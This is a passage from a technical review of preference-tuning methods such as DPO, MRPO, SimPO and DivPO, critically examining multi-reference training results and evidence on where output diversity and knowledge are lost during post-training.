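Le and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, using each model as the second reference for the other. They trained for three passes on three small preference datasets and for one pass on three large ones. In most runs they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the tuned model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen answer.

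| Dataset | Training pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, MRPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (general) | 364 | 93.9 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| S2 (machine learning) | 502 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| S3 (mathematics) | 2,178 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| HelpSteer | 8,100 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 69.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Nectar | 164,000 | 75.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

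MRPO did better in all twelve comparisons. Llama gained more than Mistral, which Le and colleagues attribute to Mistral being stronger on these tasks and therefore a more useful second reference. The largest gain, 6.5 points on S3, is also among the least certain, because the S3 test set has only 242 pairs and the standard deviation over five runs was above 5 points for both methods. The difference is about two standard errors.

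A more serious difficulty is that Le and colleagues scored the two methods by different rules. They computed DPO's implicit reward against its single reference and MRPO's against the combined one. A model that training had left unchanged would tie on every pair under DPO's rule, because its log-ratios would all be zero. Under MRPO's rule, the same model would be marked right or wrong on most pairs, depending only on how the references disagree. In the worked example above, it would be marked wrong because the combined reference favours the chosen answer by more than the first reference does. If the second reference favoured the rejected answer, the model would be marked right. The difference in scoring may therefore have produced some of MRPO's measured advantage, and may also have hidden some of its real advantage. The same problem affects the reward margins, which were 10 to 20% larger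 for MRPO on the large datasets.

The 2025 AAAI version of Le and colleagues' paper adds other ways of using two references. With Llama as the starting model, reinforcement learning with both penalties scored 67.6% on S1 and 50.6% on S3. Adding a distillation penalty toward Mistral to the DPO loss gave 78.4% and 46.9%. Averaging separate DPO losses gave 95.6% and 41.1%, although the S3 score was 45.6% in the earlier version. Scores below 50% are worse than guessing, so a second reference did harm on the mathematics pairs under most methods.

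MRPO itself made results worse there without clipping. The next table gives its accuracy on S3 for different values of ε_max, with Llama as the starting model. The second reference is Mistral in one column and a copy of Llama with further SFT on a different dataset in the other.

| ε_max | Second reference: Mistral | Second reference: another Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as DPO) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
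| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| No clipping | 0.45 | 0.51 |

With Mistral and loose clipping, the training loss sometimes rose to 10 or to infinity. Le and colleagues conclude that diverse references help most if clipping keeps training stable. The table supports this for one dataset, but the gain depends on a single setting, ε_max, and 0.1 was the best of four values on the same small test set. At that value, the second reference can change an answer's log-probability by only about 5% on average, so the amount of difference that helps is also small.

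### Benchmark gains and where they came from

Benchmarks avoid the scoring problem because they grade the tuned model's answers or probabilities without using a reference model. Le and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama, Mistral and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on UltraFeedback, each time with the other two models as additional references. They tested the results on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

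| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 49.6 | 44.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral | DPO | 53.7 | 53.3 | 65.0 |
| Mistral | MRPO | 60.5 | 51.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama | None | 23.9 | 37.8 | 51.0 |
| Llama | DPO | 22.0 | 39.5 | 51.4 |
| Llama | MRPO | 24.3 | 45.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen | None | 21.1 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen | DPO | 18.7 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen | MRPO | 23.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |

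(The printed average for untuned Llama does not match its six printed scores, which average 48.9.)

MRPO averaged 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than DPO, but no spread over repeated runs was reported. With two references instead of three, the gain was 0.4 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Llama. The gains were uneven across benchmarks. On Mistral, the whole improvement came from GSM8K, and the average over the other five benchmarks was the same for both methods. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, MRPO scored lower than DPO with all three starting models.

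If the critics' argument is right, a tuned model should pick up its references' strengths, but the mathematics scores do not fit that prediction. Mistral scored 6.8 points higher on GSM8K with MRPO than with DPO, even though its two additional references, Llama and Qwen, solve fewer than half as many of these problems as Mistral does. Llama, which had Mistral as a reference, finished only 0.4 points above its untuned score. Le and colleagues' other argument, that several penalties restrain the model more firmly, fits these figures better. DPO lowered the GSM8K scores of both Llama and Qwen, and MRPO prevented the loss.

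The TruthfulQA results offer some support for the idea that knowledge transfers from the reference models. Llama, the weakest of the three on this benchmark, gained 5.8 points over DPO when the other two served as references. Qwen was already the strongest and gained almost nothing, while Mistral lost 1.9 points.

The starting model mattered far more than the choice of references. Adding Mistral and Qwen as references raised Llama's average by one point over DPO, whereas the average with plain DPO was 13.6 points higher for Mistral than for Llama. Le and colleagues also tried passing knowledge to the smaller 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, using the 7-billion-parameter Mistral as the second reference. TinyLlama's average was 38.9 before training, 39.2 after DPO and 39.4 after MRPO.

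The AAAI version also reports that MRPO outperformed DPO by 13.7% in helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge. This comparison does use text that the models wrote, but it rates only the quality of answers, so a model could win by giving the same good answer every time.

### Seven references for a small model

Wu and Echarghaoui started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used seven reference models, including the starting model, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and another 5,000 from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers, and trained for one pass. They repeated the UltraFeedback runs with three random samples and the SafeRLHF runs with five.

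They consider Le and colleagues' confidence weights statistically unsound because the weights come from the same labelled pairs that the loss then uses. The objection is only partly right. The weights depend on the absolute size of each gap, so they would be the same if the annotator had chosen the other answer, and the label itself does not leak into them. But a confident reference can be confidently wrong, and Wu and Echarghaoui tried four alternatives:

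- Validation confidence: the weights are proportional to each reference's average gap on separate validation pairs.
- Validation accuracy: the weights are proportional to how often each reference gives the chosen answer the higher probability per token.
- Sliding window: the weights for each batch come from the references' gaps on the previous batch. In one variant, the most confident reference gets all the weight.
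- Thompson sampling: the algorithm picks one reference per batch at random, and favours references whose earlier batches improved validation accuracy.

They combined these weights with MRPO's harmonic loss or with an average of separate DPO losses. For comparison, they ran DPO with each of the seven references alone. Unlike Le and colleagues, they scored every method by the same rule, which ignores the references. A model counts as right on a pair if it gives the chosen answer the higher probability per token.

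On SafeRLHF, DPO with any one of six single reference models beat every multi-reference method. The same was true on UltraFeedback, except that averaged DPO losses with validation-accuracy weights had a higher mean accuracy than all the single references, though the error bars were wide. The paper is inconsistent about this result, since one passage lists the same weighting scheme among those that failed to train on UltraFeedback. Averaged losses matched or beat the harmonic loss in nearly every case, the reverse of what Le and colleagues had found.

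Phi-3-Medium, the largest of the seven references, was the only one that performed poorly when used alone. Wu and Echarghaoui describe it as the most overconfident and incorrect, and weighting references by confidence gave it most of the influence. A reference's own accuracy was also only weakly correlated with the result of training with it, at 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback, with a standard error of 0.31 on UltraFeedback.

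Thompson sampling was supposed to find the best reference during training, but its feedback was too noisy. In at least 30% of batches, a single update did not change validation accuracy. Switching references between batches may also have kept changing the direction of the updates. In a representative SafeRLHF run, accuracy fell at one or two of ten checkpoints under single-reference DPO, compared with as many as four or five under the other methods.

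The invalid gradients described earlier complicate the comparison. On UltraFeedback, they also affected the sliding-window weights. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the harmonic mean behaves like a minimum over the references, and that the difference between two of these minima is very sensitive to small changes. This explanation is incomplete, because a small change in the references' log-probabilities changes each minimum by no more than the same amount, and the references stay frozen during training. A fault elsewhere in the training code would also fit the symptoms.

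The loss that Wu and Echarghaoui write out also doesn't clip the references' log-probabilities. In Le and colleagues' own test, MRPO without clipping did worse than DPO. Wu and Echarghaoui's result is therefore stronger evidence against combining unclipped references than against MRPO as designed. They mention that they used a small starting model, trained it briefly on few examples, ran few repetitions and didn't tune β or the learning rate. They add that their references performed about equally well, so larger differences between references might change the outcome.

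Their division of log-probabilities by answer length also reduces the effect of changing the reference. With β = 0.1 and two 100-token answers, it makes the loss the same as ordinary DPO's at β = 0.001. Suppose one reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability 0.4 per token higher than the rejected answer's, and another gives it one 0.2 lower. Swapping these references changes the margin by 0.06, which at the start of training shifts the pair's weight in the gradient by only about 0.015. The formula therefore roughly predicts the similar results from six references. Phi-3 could stand out because its gaps were so much larger.

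### An analogy with ridge regression

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the preference data supply most of what the model learns and that the reference serves mainly as a check on grammatical coherence. They compare it to ridge regression, which fits coefficients b by minimising

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖².

The second term pulls every coefficient toward zero. Statisticians use it to keep the estimates stable, not because they think zero is a good answer, and they focus on choosing λ. On this view, developers should tune β instead of looking for better reference models.

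Ridge regression also shows why several references reduce to one. Penalties toward several points b_k, with weights λ_k, satisfy

Σ_k λ_k‖b − b_k‖² = λ‖b − b̄‖² + constant,

where λ is the sum of the weights and b̄ is the weighted average of the points. The geometric mean plays the same part for reverse KL.

The analogy is less reassuring about diversity. When the data provide no evidence about a coefficient, ridge regression sets it to the value that minimises the penalty, so the choice of that value matters most where evidence is lacking. Preference pairs likewise provide no evidence about most possible answers. In DPO, however, the reference affects only the answers in the pairs, so the rest depend largely on the starting weights. Wu and Echarghaoui kept the starting weights fixed and tested accuracy only on preference pairs, where the data provide the most evidence. A reference could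 have little effect on that accuracy and still affect which synonyms or dialect forms the model uses.

They also describe experiments in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, though its February 2025 text contains none. By their account, all of these experiments use two references, so the results don't show whether the exact geometric-mean method stays stable with more than two. The implementation also recomputes the references' outputs throughout training. Wu and Echarghaoui saved computing time by calculating them once in advance, an option Le and colleagues also mention.

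### Averaged, moving and swapped references

In *SALSA*, Chegini and colleagues (2024) combine models before reinforcement learning begins, by averaging the weights of two independently trained SFT models and using the result as the reference. This produces a single network with a single tokeniser, so it avoids the mismatched log-probabilities that destabilise MRPO. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* objects that the approach lacks theoretical guarantees. Averaging weights also differs from averaging probabilities, so none of the results for the three means applies to it. Weight averaging normally requires models with the same architecture and a common pretrained ancestor, and two such models are unlikely to combine the different bodies of knowledge that the critics have in mind.

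TR-DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, lets the reference move. During training, the method either shifts the reference's weights gradually toward the tuned model's or replaces them with a copy at regular intervals. This frees the tuned model from its starting point, but the formula for the target distribution suggests a cost. If each stage reached its target before the next copy, every stage would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and after m stages the target would be

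π_m(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(m · r(x, y)/β).

This is the target of ordinary DPO with β divided by m, so ten stages at β = 1 would amplify a small preference as much as one stage at β = 0.1. Real training may stop well short of each target, but a moving reference does not protect against amplifying small preferences.

Liu, Liu and Cohan, whose tests of β appeared earlier, also replaced the usual reference with stronger models. They found that a stronger reference helped only when it resembled the model being tuned. This agrees with the MRPO results, in which Mistral helped Llama only after clipping brought its log-probabilities close to Llama's. The need for similarity limits the value of choosing references for their differences, since the models that could add the most are also the hardest to use. Liu, Liu and Cohan judged the tuned models by the quality of their answers, so they did not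 show how the stronger references affected variety.

### Losses without a reference model

If the reference handicaps rare forms, the most direct remedy is to remove it from the loss. SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), replaces DPO's log-ratios with the tuned model's own average log-probability per token:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win. Training ranks answers by the same probabilities that the finished model uses to write them. If annotators split evenly between two wordings of equal length, the loss is lowest when the model gives both the same probability, however rare one of them was before training. SimPO therefore removes the disadvantage that rare forms keep under DPO's target, at least for forms that appear in the pairs.

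Removing the reference model does not stop the amplification of small preferences. For a 60/40 preference between two 20-token wordings, with β = 2 and γ = 0, the loss is lowest when the model favours the preferred wording by about 58 to 1. DPO gives the same odds at β = 0.1 with a reference that finds both wordings equally likely. A margin of γ = 1 raises the odds to about 1,500 to 1. The odds are higher still for longer answers, because the loss fixes the difference in log-probability per token, so the total difference grows with length. These are idealised optima that a short training run may not reach, but they show that a model can lose variety even without a reference in its loss.

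ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Its loss is

L = L_SFT(y_w) − λ log σ( log[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)] ),

where odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)) and P(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The SFT term imitates the chosen answers. If annotators choose one of two single-word answers 60% of the time, that word makes up 60% of the chosen answers, and the SFT term alone would reproduce the 60/40 split. The second term alone would settle at about 55/45, so the combined optimum lies between the two. For long answers the second term can favour a much more uneven split, but the SFT term still pulls toward the annotators' proportions.

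The SFT term also pulls the model toward whatever style the chosen answers share. If GPT-4 wrote most of them, the model will learn to write more like GPT-4. Without the reference model, this influence comes from whoever wrote the training answers rather than from a frozen model. The same is true of contrastive preference optimization, a translation method that combines a reference-free loss with SFT.

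### The missing test

To test whether a single reference narrows the output, researchers would need to train models from the same starting weights on the same preference pairs, change only the reference, and measure the diversity of the models' answers. Wu and Echarghaoui came close with seven single-reference runs in which they changed only the reference, but they did not measure diversity. Their code is public, so others could repeat the runs and sample several answers to each prompt, as Kirk and colleagues did when they compared stages of training.

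A repetition would need a stronger penalty than the original experiment, whose length-normalised loss gave the reference very little influence. Ordinary DPO at several values of β between 0.1 and 1 would be more informative. At least one reference should use a wider range of wordings than the starting model, because comparing seven models that phrase their answers similarly could not show whether breadth helps. That reference could be a model trained on pooled answers from several others, which would also test whether one broad reference can replace several narrower ones.

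Researchers should vary the starting model independently of the reference. In ordinary DPO the two are the same model, so their effects can't be separated. With two models, A and B, there are four combinations of starting model and reference. If diversity depended on the reference, that would support the critics' explanation. If it depended on the starting model, the inherited weights would be what limits diversity, and adding references would do little to help. If all four tuned models lost variety in the same way, the preference pairs or the loss function would be the more likely cause, and testing a second set of pairs could help distinguish them. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) makes that kind of change by selecting different pairs while keeping the reference.

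Some of the preference pairs should contain rare forms that annotators like as much as the common ones, and others should omit those forms. DPO's formulas predict that the reference model matters for forms that appear in the pairs and has little direct effect on forms that don't. The comparison must also hold quality constant, because a poor reference model could raise the usual diversity scores by making the text less coherent.

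## When in training output diversity falls

In an early comparison of training stages, Kirk and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. Their RLHF models started as copies of the SFT models, and training penalised them for moving away, as DPO is meant to do. Answers to the same prompt still varied substantially less after RLHF than after SFT. Answers to different prompts also varied less, but only on some measures. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike the training data, so Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and generalisation.

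The summarisation models used a β of 0.05, which early experiments suggested would balance performance against over-optimising the reward. At that value, the amplification described earlier turns a 60/40 preference between equally common wordings into odds of about 3,300 to 1, so a loss of variety is unsurprising. But the comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed. For the instruction-following task, the SFT model had learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and its own answers may have lacked variety before RLHF began.

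### Diversity after each stage

Some developers now publish a model's weights after every stage of training, so researchers can measure each stage separately. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B through SFT, DPO and finally reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its SFT examples came from two teacher models. The Instruct version answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, removed the reasoning text and measured the embedding distance between answers.

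*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a simpler test. It asked for one-word answers in 96 categories ("Name a tree"), 20 times at each stage, and calculated the entropy of the answers. The table gives both sets of results as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Embedding distance | 38% | 34% | 38% |
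| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Embedding distance | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 7B | One-word entropy | 62% | 49% | 47% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | One-word entropy | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Tülu 3 8B | One-word entropy | 75% | 73% | 77% |

In every row, more variety was lost by the end of SFT than during DPO. DPO still removed more than a third of the remaining variety in the Instruct model, compared with about a tenth in the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues think the Think model lost less mainly because it had little variety left after SFT. But the two models also used different preference pairs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the starting model from that of the DPO data.

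The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, so diversity fell to 38% and then rose to 62% when the model trained on more varied examples. This is good evidence that the loss depends on the training data and that later training can partly reverse it, although some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a collapsed model. The amount of SFT also matters, since *When RL Fails after SFT* found very low entropy after excessive SFT.

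Comparisons with a base model probably exaggerate how much diversity SFT removes, because a base model often fails to answer the question and its irrelevant continuations count as variety. Parikh checked this by comparing the probabilities that the model gives at each training stage to about six common answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that percentage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the most common answer's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%, so it did narrow the output, but less than the fall in entropy suggests.

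Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, left the base model out of their comparison of training stages for a similar reason. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Largely the same prompts had the most uniform answers after SFT and at the end of training, with rank correlations between stages of 0.87 to 0.99.

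The prompts came from a collection known to produce similar answers, so these similarity levels are not typical of all requests. A modest rise in similarity can also mean a larger loss of variety. For example, a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a quarter of the remaining distance between answers. This may partly explain why Fortier and colleagues found DPO's effect small while Karouzos and colleagues found it large in the Instruct model.

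Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributed the loss to DPO in narrative writing, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Their own results suggest that the stage responsible depends on the data and the task as well as the method. They also measured six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no SFT, DPO or KL penalty. These models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so a model can retain diversity without a reference model. However, they solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

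The diversity left after SFT is the important figure for the dispute about DPO, because the SFT model normally serves as the reference. The Think model kept 38% of the base model's diversity after SFT, and a stronger penalty during DPO would have held it closer to that level.

### Preferences already present in base models

SFT may create this narrowness or bring out preferences that the base model already has. Fortier and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They had base models complete metaphors that began with phrases such as "time is", and in one condition they put a cheerful assistant's opening before the phrase. With that opening, the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to a river in 87 of 100 metaphors, and the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models called it a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Without the opening, Llama's metaphors for time were much more varied. A base model can therefore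 have high diversity overall and still be narrow when it writes as an assistant.

They then fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. For four of the five subjects tested, the tuned model favoured one comparison, although none of those comparisons appeared in the training examples. Adding one metaphor that used the favoured comparison made it appear in 48 to 92% of answers. When the added metaphor used the sixth most common comparison instead, that comparison appeared in only 1 to 12% of answers. The model did not adopt comparisons to food, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

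Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it. Parikh also describes a preference for the word "serendipity" that seems to appear with SFT. When he asked the OLMo 3.1 32B base model to pick any word, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT, it was the most common answer, at 14%, and DPO and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 7% and 2%. The word is rare in the SFT data, but some examples include a simulated random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, because no one has retrained the model without those examples.

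The base model's preferences do not simply follow word frequency. Of the answers that models gave, the one with the highest word frequency was also the most popular in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. Models name carrots far more often than potatoes, for example, although "potato" is the more common word. Later training also changes how consistently a model gives the same answer. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 share a pretrained ancestor, but v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7.

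Using the base model as DPO's reference would therefore give a wider spread of answers, but many of the favourites would stay the same.

### Different preference pairs with the same reference

DivPO (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Diverse Preference Optimization*) keeps DPO's loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. The model generates a pool of answers to each prompt, and each answer is scored for quality. A parameter ρ sets how far below the best score an answer can fall and still count as good, and how far above the worst it can rise and still count as poor. The chosen answer is the rarest of the good ones, and the rejected answer is the most common of the poor ones. An answer can count as rare because it has a low probability under the model, because it uses infrequent words, or because another language model rated it so.

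The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first task was to invent people, giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. The untuned model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers for the preference pairs as it learns. The table covers 10,000 outputs from each model. Diversity is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

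| Training | Diversity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. Online DivPO produced more than six times as much variety as online DPO.

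The untuned model's score is misleadingly high because it produced fewer valid outputs, and values repeat more often as the number of outputs grows. Its 4,551 valid outputs contained about 1,100 distinct values per attribute, while DPO's 9,925 contained about 2,000. Ordinary DPO may not have narrowed the choice of names and cities. Online DPO clearly narrowed it, with only about 850 distinct values in nearly 10,000 valid outputs.

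That collapse more likely came from the training process itself, because neither the reference nor a preference for common names explains it. Each DPO pair matched a valid output with an invalid one, and every valid output had the same reward, so a model that reached its target distribution would have kept the reference's variety among valid outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that in online training, a model whose answers become more alike also produces more uniform training data. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described could add to this. However, the task used only one prompt, which may have made the collapse unusually severe.

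Most of DivPO's pairs for this task matched a rare valid output with a common valid one, so they trained the model to prefer rare outputs. This reverses the typicality bias in human preferences. If the reward contains −b · log π_ref instead of +b · log π_ref, the exponent on the reference in the target becomes 1 − b/β. At b = β, equally good answers become equally probable, whatever their probabilities under the reference. Real DivPO labels don't correspond to a fixed b, because the rarer answer is always the chosen one, but the formula shows why the pairs can undo the reference's bias.

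In the experiment, DivPO raised diversity far above the reference model's level, which shows that a single reference need not cap diversity. The experiment does not show that ordinary preference data caused the original loss, because DivPO's pairs, unlike ordinary pairs, deliberately reward rarity.

A second experiment is more informative about ordinary data. Lanchantin and colleagues asked a model for five words that might appear in a story with a given title, and used a reward model to rank 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles. They used the highest-scoring answer for each title as the SFT target, and paired it with the lowest-scoring one for DPO. The untuned model then wrote stories from each model's words.

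| Source of the story's keywords | Distinct words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| SFT | 704 | 0.1633 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |

SFT and DPO reduced the diversity of the stories by almost the same amount, although SFT has no reference model in its loss. Both train toward the highest-scoring answer for every title, which is probably the main cause here. On the five-word lists, DivPO at ρ = 30% was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the temperature of the untuned model. DivPO was at least as diverse as these alternatives at any given quality score, so adjusting the penalty was not as effective as changing the pairs.

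### Similar answers from different models

Critics of the single reference want to get variety from other models, which works only if those models give different answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended queries and found that models often repeat themselves. Parikh recounts that they found even stronger similarity between different models' answers. They also reported that reward models and language-model judges prefer the common answers. If so, preference pairs labeled by such models would favor common answers, as typicality bias in people does.

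Parikh also cites an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found under a stricter test that 20 to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the similarity threshold Jiang and colleagues used. Some excess similarity remained after this correction, but embedding distance had overstated it.

One-word answers avoid the problem because they either match or do not. Parikh sent each of his 96 requests eight times to each of 105 models from more than twenty developers. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses, and the large developers' models agreed with each other slightly more than the full group did. The exceptions were also alike, with "mustard" making up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

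People's answers vary more than the models' do. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded people's first responses, the most common answer made up 36% of human responses on average, compared with 69% of the models' answers. Countries were an exception, because 66% of the American participants named the United States, which the models hardly ever did. The human data came from students in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so the two tasks do not match exactly.

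These results are discouraging for multi-reference training. If two references both output "oak" 95% of the time, their average will still output it about 95% of the time, whichever mean a developer uses. Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer in 14 of the categories shared with the human data. Across all 105 models, these answers were about as varied as an even split between 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. One-word answers to simple requests may understate how much models differ in longer writing, but they cast doubt on the assumption that models from different developers have complementary tendencies.

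Some models did give different answers. Almost a third of Phi-4's answers came from no other model, and most of those Parikh checked by hand were valid. The most varied models had generally had light post-training or training to play characters, and many of them moved back toward the common answers at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer. Such a model offers little to a user who sees only that answer, but it could be more useful as a DPO reference, because the target distribution depends on all the probabilities, not only the highest.

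### Variety among good answers

Much of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes, which the measure proposed by Shypula and colleagues excludes. Suppose that in sixteen attempts a base model gives four usable answers, all different, while a tuned model gives fifteen usable answers of six different kinds. The base model's usable answers are more varied for their number, but the tuned model gives the user six different good options instead of four. Fortier and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that preference-tuned models can do better than both base and SFT models by this kind of count.

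To estimate how much of the loss is of this harmless kind, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57 to 64% for mathematics. On two sets of programming tasks, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the apparent narrowing there came from removing faulty programs.

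The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample several answers and take a vote. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of sixteen answers to each GSM8K problem, the base model's accuracy rose by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, since it already solved 93% of the problems. But at equal accuracy, models with more varied correct answers still gained more from voting.

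Lake, Choi and Durrett offer another defence of tuned models in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025). They argue that alignment removes poor content and combines information that a base model would spread over several answers into one longer answer. For example, a model that always replies "sofa, couch or settee" shows every user all three words but has no within-prompt diversity, so it scores lower than a model that shows each user only one of the three, chosen at random.

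This defence applies best to questions with several compatible answers. It cannot explain the results of the one-word tests, because a single word cannot combine several answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that, after tuning, the Instruct model's answers to prompts about values contradicted one another less often. This could mean either that each answer now covers several views or that some views have disappeared.

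Fiction is the clearest case of a real loss, because one story cannot contain the others a model might have written. The base model's sixteen stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 entirely different stories, while those from the finished Think and Instruct models were about as varied as 2.6. A language-model judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

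## Whether knowledge is lost or only appears less often

If a tuned model never outputs Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso, it may have lost the fact, or it may still encode the fact but rarely output it. It may also never have learned the fact, even though another possible reference model had. Critics of using a single reference model say that it restricts knowledge, but they don't distinguish between these three cases, each of which needs a different test.

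### Tests for the three cases

Researchers usually test for lost knowledge by running a benchmark before and after tuning. A lower score may be caused by a new answer format rather than lost knowledge. The benchmark can also miss a change in what the model mentions unprompted, because a model may pick the right city from four options and still never bring it up on its own.

Repeated sampling can detect facts that a model retains but that rarely appear in its answers. If a fact appears in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% in 100 answers and 95% in 300. Its absence from a sample therefore does not prove that the model has lost it.

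Two other tests check whether the model still holds facts that no longer appear in its output. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activations, then test it on facts it was not trained on. In brief retraining, they train the model on some of the facts it now gets wrong and test it on the others. If the model then gets the others right too, it had probably kept them, since the retraining did not supply them.

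A model that lacks a fact after DPO may never have learned it, so researchers have to test the starting model too. "Forgetting" can also refer to something other than facts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measures forgetting over successive rounds of DPO by how strongly the model still favours the chosen answers over the rejected ones in a fixed set. A model could lose this preference without losing any facts.

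### The alignment tax

Early work on RLHF found that models became worse at some standard tasks as they learned to satisfy annotators, a loss that researchers called the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss throughout training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts, then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later.

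These results are weak evidence about whether the model lost stored facts. In reading comprehension, the answer is in the passage the model receives, and the F1 score measures word overlap with a short correct answer. "It was in Paris" scores 0.4 against "Paris", so a model that starts to answer in full sentences loses points without losing any knowledge. The common-sense questions come closer to testing knowledge, and the model improved on them before it declined.

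Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights and penalties on changes to the outputs. All of them reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before RLHF with those from after it gave the best trade-off.

They also applied a version of this averaging, with proportions that varied by layer, to Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers had trained with DPO from an SFT version of Mistral 7B. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2 and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Moving the DPO model part of the way back to its starting point improved both its older skills and its answers. But an averaged model can outperform both of the models it combines, so the gains do not measure how much DPO had weakened those skills.

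### Knowledge scores after DPO

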